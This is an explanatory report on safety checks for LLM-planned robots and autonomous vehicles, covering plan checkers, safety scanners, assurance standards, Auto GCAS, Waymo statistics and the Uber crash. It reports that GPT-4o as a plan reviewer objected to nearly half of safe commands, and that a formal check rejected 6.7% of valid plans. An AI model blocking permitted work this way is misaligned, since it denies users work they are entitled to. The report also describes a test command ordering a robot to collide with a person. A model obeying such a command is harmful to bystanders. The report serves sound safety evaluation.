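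Newer models still make many translation errors. In *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation*, Bayat, Ozay and colleagues (2026) had several models translate English sentences into LTL. Without examples in the prompt, Claude Opus 4.7 got 68% right and GPT-5.5 got 63%. The sentences came from randomly generated formulas with up to 80 elements, and accuracy fell as the formulas grew, so most safety rules are probably easier to translate. But on 42 requirements from an earlier benchmark with shorter formulas, the two models got only 29 and 31 right.

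*Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) found that models did well on most requirements but often reversed the if-then in one of them. Suppose the warehouse robot must stand still if a forklift is in the aisle. The reversed formula lets the robot drive beside the forklift and forbids it from standing still when there is no forklift.

Bayat and colleagues use fixed grammar rules to turn each formula back into English and ask the user to confirm it. Most people would notice something wrong with "if the robot stands still, a forklift is in the aisle". Engineers could also check once a template such as "never enter region X" and let ordinary software fill in every region the map marks as closed. The robot would then need no language model to translate rules during operation, but it could no longer recognize a new hazard such as the hammer.

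### Wrong maps and hidden routes

Even with a correct formula, the checker can approve a bad plan if the map is wrong. For example, it will accept a plan that goes through aisle 4 if nobody has marked the aisle as closed. *A Review Of Robotic World Models For Dynamic Environments* (2026) warns that a plan can also become outdated before the robot carries it out, because people move objects and close doors. Such failures are hard to detect, according to the review. In a demonstration by Ravichandran and colleagues, someone told the robot to find a person and collide with them. The map contained no people at first, so RoboGuard let the robot explore. After the robot detected a person and added them to the map, RoboGuard wrote a new constraint and stopped the approach. The checker therefore has to run again whenever the map changes, and it can't protect a person the robot hasn't detected.

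A plan can also pass a check of its text and still break a rule when the robot carries it out. In the repaired warehouse plan, `goto(packing)` doesn't mention aisle 4, so it passes both rules. But if the shortest route to packing runs through aisle 4, the robot will break the second rule. *GARV* (Das, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) solves this by replacing each `goto` with the regions along its route before the automaton checks the plan. In a test on 12 plans constructed to contain a hidden violation of this kind, the ordinary check accepted all 12 and the expanded check rejected them all.

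They also ran RoboGuard on 14 cases with the planner from its original tests. In five cases, interface errors left the plan without a verdict. A robot should treat such plans as refused. Four of the other nine plans led through a forbidden area, and RoboGuard accepted two of them. The cases were designed to expose the problem and no robot moved, so they don't show how often it occurs in practice.

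GARV can also search for a safe detour. It found one in 72 of 90 tests and found none within the permitted length in the other 18. Deleting the forbidden area from the map gave the same result every time, so this simpler method is probably enough for an aisle that is always closed. The full method is useful for rules that depend on order, such as entering an aisle only after an inspection. With either method, the navigation software must follow the route that passed the check.

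A robot on a safe route can still hit someone who steps into its path, so it also needs a filter on its individual motions. The route check and the motion filter can share rules. In *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots*, Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues (2026) use a vision-language model to infer rules, such as keeping away from a wet-floor sign, from camera images and enforce them with a control barrier function.

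### A second language model or a formal checker

A second language model can review a plan without any formulas, and in one comparison this worked better than a formal checker. In *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*, Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025) tested both methods on plans from a general planning benchmark, not from robots. GPT-5 judged the plans with 99.6% accuracy. When it instead described each plan in a formal language for a model checker, a program that searches for rule violations, 6.9% of the results were unusable and accuracy on the rest was 95.9%. The formal method's main error was rejecting valid plans. It rejected 6.7% of them, compared with 0.35% when GPT-5 judged them directly.

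The model checker follows fixed rules, so the extra errors most likely came from the descriptions GPT-5 wrote for it. This is a good reason not to let a language model rewrite the whole problem for every plan. A robot's plan is already a list of skills, so engineers can describe those skills once and test the description. The result is little evidence of how well a checker would work with such a tested description.

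A programmed check does better when it can read the facts directly. *OpenComputer* (2026) tested software agents on computer tasks. Its programmed check, which could read the exact state of each application, agreed with human judges on 113 of 120 tasks, while a language model agreed with them on 95. A robot has only its map, so its formal checker will have less of an advantage.

The reviewer's overall accuracy can be misleading. If 5 plans in 100 are unsafe, a reviewer that approves everything is 95% accurate. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) recommends measuring how often the reviewer accepts the planner's actual errors, since a second model helps only if its errors differ from the planner's.

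The two methods suit different hazards. A formal checker is better for closed areas, the order of steps and preconditions, because engineers can write these down exactly. A language model can detect a hazard that no rule covers, such as the bottle with unknown contents. *VerifyLLM* (2025) combines the two methods by giving the reviewing model an LTL version of the task, which improved its reviews.

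Requiring both RoboGuard and GPT-4o to approve a plan would block more useful work. In Obi and colleagues' benchmark, RoboGuard accepted 75% of the safe commands and GPT-4o accepted 52%. Together they would have accepted at most 52%, and as few as 27% if they objected to different commands. When GPT-4o objected to a safe command, it always asked the user a question instead of refusing. A worker could have answered these questions before the robot started, but they came up for nearly half of the safe commands.

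## What do deployed systems combine, and what does their record show?

Most deployed systems keep a simple way of stopping or recovering outside the complex software, and add spare sensors, speed limits and human help. The clearest field evidence for a single pattern comes from fighter aircraft, where Lockheed Martin credits an automatic recovery system with saving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots. Waymo's robotaxis have a much larger record, with about 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, but it covers the whole service, so it doesn't show how much the backup systems contribute.

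### A scanner wired to the brakes

Many industrial mobile robots carry a safety-rated laser scanner that sweeps a horizontal plane a little above the floor. When something enters a protective zone that engineers have programmed ahead of the robot, the scanner switches off an output, and a safety controller cuts the motor power and applies the brakes. The learned detector and the navigation software run on a different computer and can't block this signal. An industrial arm can use the same arrangement, with a scanner that covers the surrounding floor and a safety controller that slows or stops the arm.

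The zone has to match the robot's speed. The warehouse robot needs 1.4 m to stop from 2 m/s but about 16 cm from 0.5 m/s. With a single zone long enough for full speed, it could never drive up to a shelf. The safety controller can switch between zones using its own wheel sensors. If the navigation software chose the zone, one bug could leave the 16 cm zone active at full speed, and the robot would brake far too late.

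This design combines a monitor with a backup that can only brake. It does not protect against a load that sticks out at chest height or an arm that drops a box. Public collision counts for such robots are scarce, so the case for the design rests mainly on the safety ratings of its parts.

### How standards give credit for structure

The current edition of ISO 13849-1, from 2023, rates the safety functions of machines from performance level a to e. At level d, a common level for safety scanners, the probability of a dangerous failure is between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a million per hour. The designer works out the level from the structure of the circuit, the expected life of its parts, the share of dangerous faults that its self-tests detect, and its protection against common-cause failures. A category 3 structure usually has two channels, because no single fault may disable the safety function.

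The standard handles common-cause failures with a checklist. Designers score points for measures such as separate wiring and different technologies, and need at least 65 out of 100. The checklist encourages good practice, but it doesn't measure how often two channels fail together.

A fleet of 100 robots running around the clock accumulates 876,000 operating hours a year. At the upper limit of level d, the fleet would have just under one dangerous failure of the stopping function a year, and most of these would do no harm because nothing would be in the robot's way. The rating doesn't cover missed obstacles outside the scanner's plane, because the scanner is working as designed when it misses them.

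ISO 10218, the standard for industrial robots and their installation, uses the same kind of rating. Its 2011 edition required level d with category 3 by default, while the 2025 edition sets requirements for individual safety functions. A learned policy can run on such a robot without its own rating, as long as the rated functions can override it.

The car standard ISO 26262 uses a different scale. Salay and Czarnecki explain that it assigns each hazard an integrity level from A to D, and the safety requirements derived from that hazard inherit the level. A higher level requires more rigorous development, such as stricter testing and documentation, but the standard's approach to software doesn't focus on measuring error rates. Designers can split one level D requirement into two level B requirements if two sufficiently independent elements each meet the original requirement. ISO/PAS 8800,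 published in 2024, adds guidance for AI in road vehicles, including how to handle training data and how to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable.

Aviation goes furthest in assigning different assurance levels to a monitor and the function it monitors. The levels run from A, the most demanding, to E. According to Fenn and colleagues, designers typically develop a simple monitor to level A and the complex function only to level C. When a system has a backup, conventional practice can put the primary at A and the backup at C. Fenn and colleagues suggest reversing this when the primary is learned, so that the conventional backup has the higher level.

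The lower level is available only under certain conditions:

- Designers can take the credit only once. If they have already lowered a landing detector's level because the aircraft has a second landing system, they can't lower it again because a monitor checks the detector.
- No failure of the learned function may disable the monitor, so the two need separation in hardware, memory and processor time.
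- Any step that both use must meet the monitor's level. If the same software resizes the camera images for both, that software needs level A.

The last condition is easy to overlook because resizing an image seems harmless. Fenn and colleagues note that designers may be tempted to give the monitor the already processed inputs. The designers would then have to raise the whole learned function to the monitor's assurance level, at great cost, or lose the advantage of a better-assured monitor.

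ASTM F3269 is the standard practice for runtime assurance on aircraft with complex functions. It was last revised in 2021, going by the edition that Fenn and colleagues cite. The monitors, the switch and the backup generally form a wrapper around the untrusted function, and this wrapper has trusted inputs and a higher assurance level than the function. In the oldest large-scale example in service, the wrapper is around a human pilot.

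### Aircraft that pull themselves up

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, entered service on US Air Force F-16s in late 2014. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, the system combines the aircraft's position and performance with a stored terrain map to predict whether the aircraft will hit the ground. If a collision is imminent, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g. The pilot can override it.

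Hobbs and colleagues describe how Auto GCAS saved a student pilot in May 2016. He lost consciousness in a turn at nearly 9 g, and his F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 feet in less than ten seconds. His instructor radioed him three times to recover. The system then took over and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

The backup's job is much simpler than the pilot's. It has one manoeuvre and no mission, and because terrain doesn't move, it can use a stored map where a warehouse robot needs perception. The map can't help it avoid other aircraft, for which Lockheed Martin and the US government developed a separate system.

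Lockheed Martin credits automatic ground collision avoidance with saving 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. Even the higher count may be out of date, because parts of Lockheed Martin's page were written around 2019. In December 2026, the head of the company's Israeli division put the count at no fewer than 12 aircraft and 13 pilots, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026).

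Each count of saves depends on a judgement that the aircraft would otherwise have crashed. EurAsian Times reports that the Air Force Safety Center counts three saves of F-22s, while Lockheed Martin accepts only one. The disagreement seems to come from different available data and software versions. In one of the three incidents, the system took control 4,520 feet above the water, with the nose 42 degrees down at 800 mph. On that path, the jet would have hit the water in under six seconds.

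Even so, an Auto GCAS save is better evidence that a backup prevented an accident than most takeovers are. Many of the 109 takeovers on Desai and colleagues' simulated drone may have been unnecessary, because a worst-case check triggered them. By contrast, Air Combat Command requires Auto GCAS to activate only when needed to prevent a ground collision. Waiting until the last moment makes each save more convincing, but it leaves less room for error in the map or the predicted path.

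The saves don't give a failure rate. Lockheed Martin reports that flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground accounts for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, and AFRL claims that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of these. If both figures are right, the system could prevent about 74% of all F-16 pilot deaths. Checking this would require crash rates per flight hour before and after installation, including crashes that happened despite the system. Assessing the system's drawbacks would require a count of unnecessary activations. Military users seem convinced without such published figures. Israel plans to install the system on its F-16s, and Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reports that the US Navy will install it on two more types of aircraft.

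### Learned pilots with people on board

The X-62A VISTA is a modified F-16 that experimental software can fly. In a project called Have Remy, engineers trained AI agents to evade missiles in randomized simulations and flew only the best performers, according to SlashGear's *How The US Air Force Is Training Its Missile-Dodging AI 'Pilots'*. Human pilots took off, handed over control with a tablet and stood by to take it back. In 2026, agents using live infrared data flew the aircraft through 27 autonomous intercepts in eight flights, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force expands autonomous flight tests with live, AI-enabled intercepts*.

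These flights show that learned controllers can handle a real fighter under supervision, but there are too few flights to show that the controllers are safe. Even if no pilot had intervened in any of the 27 intercepts, we could conclude with 95% confidence only that pilots would need to intervene in fewer than about 11% of intercepts. Intercepts on the same flight also share the weather and the aircraft, so they provide less evidence than 27 independent tests would.

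### Spare computers and separate sensors

A robotaxi has no driver on board to take over, so it needs more backups of its own. Waymo has described a second computer that runs all the time and can bring the car to a safe stop if the main one fails. Separate collision-avoidance software can also brake if the main software misses something in the car's path. Steering, braking and electrical power have backups too.

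These additions address different faults. The second computer protects against processor failure, as an identical spare would. The separate collision-avoidance software is closer to Perception Simplex, because it can act when the main software is running normally but makes a mistake. Its value depends on how often it misses the same obstacles as the main software.

Mobileye, a supplier of driving systems, splits its sensors into two channels. One uses only cameras and the other only radar and lidar, and each builds its own complete picture of the road users around the car. Waymo's main system combines all three types of sensor in one picture, which can resolve doubts that a single sensor would leave open. Mobileye's design makes it easier to test each channel separately, but the combined reliability still depends on how correlated their errors are. Suppose each channel makes a dangerous error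 in 1 of 10,000 hours. If the errors are independent, both channels are wrong in the same hour once in 100 million hours. With a correlation of 0.01, both are wrong about once in a million hours, and heavy rain alone could well produce a correlation that large.

Neither description includes a measurement of how often the backups prevented a crash. Waymo does publish the crash rate of its entire fleet.

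### What Waymo's crash rates compare

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. Waymo compares the number of crashes they had with the number average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The table gives approximate counts, calculated from the differences and percentages Waymo publishes.

| Crash outcome | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
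|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |

Waymo counts crashes regardless of who was at fault. For its own cars, it uses the reports that US regulators require, which include even minor contact. The figures for human drivers come from police reports and estimates of the distance driven in the same counties, and cover only passenger vehicles on roads other than motorways. Waymo then weights these figures towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most, because crowded areas have more crashes.

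For the "any injury" figure, Waymo assumes that 32% of human injury crashes are not reported to the police and raises the human benchmark to account for them. Without this adjustment, the expected number of crashes falls from 1,024 to about 696, but the reduction is still 74%, down from 82%.

The 95% figure for serious injuries is less precise because it is based on three crashes. With so few, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%, even if the benchmark were exact. Waymo does not adjust this comparison for unreported serious crashes, so the figure probably understates the reduction.

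The benchmark does not adjust for the time of day, and it includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. It therefore shows how Waymo's cars compare with present traffic, but is weaker evidence of how they compare with a sober, attentive driver. Quartz (2026) adds that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has mapped beforehand. Waymo itself publishes the analysis, but outsiders can reproduce it from public crash reports, and peer-reviewed papers describe the method.

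Waymo's vehicles had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions, 96% fewer than the 404 expected. Rear-end injury crashes were only 48% below the expected number, at 88 rather than 169, and they make up nearly half of all Waymo's injury crashes. Many of these may be unavoidable when another driver isn't paying attention, but unnecessary braking would also cause them, so a builder judging an architecture would look here first for the effects of false alarms. The published totals don't separate the two causes.

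Crash rates also leave out failures such as a stalled robotaxi blocking an ambulance, which happened during San Francisco's power cut.

### The emergency brake that was switched off

The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) covers a crash in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. An Uber test car, a modified Volvo XC90, killed a woman walking her bicycle across the road at night. The Volvo came with automatic emergency braking, but Uber disabled it whenever Uber's own software was driving.

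The main software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact but recognized an emergency only 1.2 seconds before it, according to Smart Cities Dive. In between, it kept changing its classification of her. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* explains that each change made the software treat her as a new object, so it lost her earlier path and couldn't infer that she was crossing.

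At an assumed 40 mph (17.9 m/s), with a delay of 0.2 s and braking at 7.5 m/s², the car would have needed about 25 m to stop. The software first detected the woman when the car was 100 m away. If the brakes had been triggered 1.4 seconds before the impact, the car could still have stopped in time. At 1.2 seconds, full braking would have reduced the impact speed to about 16 mph.

A separate detector only had to establish slightly earlier that something was in the car's path, without having to classify her correctly. The research chief of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety told Claims Journal (2018) that Volvo's system would have prevented the crash or made it less severe. This is an expert's opinion, and the calculation above doesn't show when Volvo's sensors would have detected her.

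Uber told investigators that it had disabled the factory braking to reduce the potential for "erratic behavior", Fortune (2018) reported. IEEE Spectrum gives another reason, that Volvo's radars could have interfered with Uber's sensors. Adding a second system to a car does create both problems. If both systems can brake independently, each may react to situations that the other already has under control. The remedy is to set a rule for which system takes priority and to test their sensors together. Uber relied on the driver instead, and its software wasn't designed to alert her.

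In later testimony to the US Senate, the NTSB said the decision removed a layer of safety redundancy. The case also shows how false alarms can make a system less safe over time. Developers have an obvious reason to remove a protective function that interferes with testing, and the loss may go unnoticed until the main software fails.

### Why a good record rarely credits one pattern

Waymo's crash statistics compare its complete service with human drivers. The cars differ from human drivers in their sensors, maps and caution, and they are never drunk. There is no comparable public fleet without the second computer or the separate collision avoidance, so these backups could account for most of the 82% reduction or hardly any of it.

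A backup's value is also hard to measure when the main software handles nearly everything. The backup then acts so rarely that even a large fleet provides few cases, and only the company's logs record what the car was about to do. In the Tempe crash, one layer was missing and a person died, but this was a single crash with several causes. Better tracking, an alert to the operator or the factory brakes might each have prevented it.

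Auto GCAS comes closest to isolating the effect of a single pattern because the Air Force added it to aircraft that pilots were already flying. Anyone with the full records could compare the same aircraft type before and after installation, though changes in training and missions would also affect the result. The builder of a new warehouse robot has no such history and has to collect the evidence directly.

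### How long a robot must run without a failure

Suppose the robot fails at each obstacle with probability p, independently of the others. It then passes n obstacles without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To support the claim that the failure rate is below p with 95% confidence, the test must be long enough that a robot with exactly that rate would pass it at most 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05.

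Taking logarithms gives n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p). The top of this fraction is about −3, and for small p the bottom is about −p, so

n ≈ 3/p.

The same formula works for hours instead of obstacles. The requirement rises to about 4.7/p if one failure occurs during the test, and to 6.3/p if two occur.

The warehouse fleet meets 2,000 obstacles an hour, which gives these test lengths:

| Claim about the failure rate | Failure-free operation needed | Time for 100 robots |
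|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 1,000 obstacles | 3,000 obstacles | 1.5 hours |
| Below 1 in a million obstacles | 3 million obstacles | 1,500 hours, about two months around the clock |
| Below 1 in a billion obstacles | 3 billion obstacles | 171 years |
| Below 1 in a billion robot-hours | 3 billion robot-hours | About 3,400 years |

The last row uses the threshold that Hobbs and colleagues give for an "extremely improbable" failure in commercial aviation. No operator can demonstrate a rate that low by running the system, so aviation relies heavily on assurance levels and independence.

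Strictly speaking, a software update restarts the count, because the new version may fail where the old one didn't. If the fleet gets new software every 30 days, each version meets at most 1.44 million obstacles. Failure-free operation alone could then never support a claim of a failure rate below about 2 per million obstacles.

The same arithmetic applies to self-driving cars. Bloomfield and colleagues quote an estimate that demonstrating safety would take hundreds of millions of miles of driving, and sometimes hundreds of billions. The United States has roughly ten road deaths per billion miles driven, so showing that a self-driving car is no worse would take about 300 million miles without a death. Waymo has driven nearly that far, but with many versions of its software. Its evidence is stronger for injuries, which are frequent enough to compare directly.

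### Faster substitutes and what they assume

Fault injection saves time by creating failures on purpose. Suppose engineers delete 300 obstacles from the learned detector's output, and the monitor catches every deletion. By the formula, the monitor's miss rate for such deletions is below 1%. If the detector has also handled 3,000 obstacles without a miss, its miss rate is below 1 in 1,000. Multiplying the two limits gives fewer than 10 joint failures per million obstacles. Supporting that claim directly would take 300,000 obstacles, instead of 3,000 and 300 deletions. The combined confidence is at least 90%, slightly lower than for either limit alone, because either one could be wrong.

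The multiplication is valid only if the deleted obstacles are as hard for the monitor to catch as the ones the detector really misses. If most of the deletions are cardboard boxes, a monitor could catch all 300 but only 40% of the real misses. The limit on joint failures would then be 600 per million obstacles, not 10. Engineers can make the test more realistic by injecting faults that resemble known misses, such as black pallets, but they can't inject faults nobody has thought of.

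The test environment can also give misleading results. Bloomfield and colleagues tested a self-driving golf cart in a simulator, which could insert obstacles and corrupt sensor data, and on rollers in a laboratory. Its lidar safety monitor was meant to brake for obstacles in the camera's blind spot. In the laboratory, the lidar missed such an obstacle or measured its distance badly, so the team moved the obstacle to where the lidar could detect it. The cart then braked much later than the lidar data indicated it should have. Its camera network also often identified a panel printed with a car as a bed.

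The blind-spot problem and the confusion with a bed had not appeared in the simulator. Its timing also varied so much between runs that the team couldn't repeat a test exactly. In the laboratory, the cramped room and the panel, rather than the cart, caused some of the problems. A coverage figure from either place would have been hard to trust, but testing in both exposed faults that testing in only one would have missed.

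An ablation measures a pattern's contribution more directly. Engineers run the robot with and without the pattern under the same conditions and compare the failures. Most of the safety filter studies did this, but the surveillance drone's 104 hours of flight included no such comparison. If the warehouse monitor cuts failures from 1,000 to 309 per million obstacles, engineers would need to test each version on about 21,500 obstacles to have an 80% chance of finding a significant difference. The fleet could do this in 11 hours per version, on a test site with soft obstacles and no people.

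Ablation is slow when the robot already rarely fails. Showing that a new monitor reduces failures from two per million obstacles to one would take about 24 million obstacles, or 16 months, for each version. Ablation also works badly for protection against rare events that engineers don't know how to stage. No company could responsibly switch off its cars' emergency braking on public roads to find out what it contributes.

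Conservative Bayesian estimates, which Littlewood and his colleagues developed, combine operating experience with earlier evidence about the design. Suppose assessors are confident with probability θ that the failure rate is at most ε, a very low value. They want to show that it is at most q, a less ambitious target. After n obstacles without a failure, the probability that the target holds is at least

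θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − q)ⁿ].

The formula is conservative because it assumes the rates that make it hardest to tell by testing whether the assessors are right. It takes the robot's rate to be ε, no better than they believe, if they are right, and just above q if they are wrong.

For the warehouse robot, let q be 1 in a million and ε be 1 in 10 million. If the assessors start with 90% confidence in the lower rate, about 830,000 obstacles without a failure make them 95% confident that the robot meets the target. This takes the fleet 415 hours, instead of the 1,500 that the simple formula requires. If they start with 50% confidence, they need about 3.3 million obstacles, slightly more than under the simple formula. The method therefore saves time only when the earlier evidence is strong. A careful analysis might justify 90% confidence for a scanner and a brake circuit, much as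 it might justify calling a simple channel possibly perfect, but it is hard to see what evidence could justify that confidence for a camera network with no specification.
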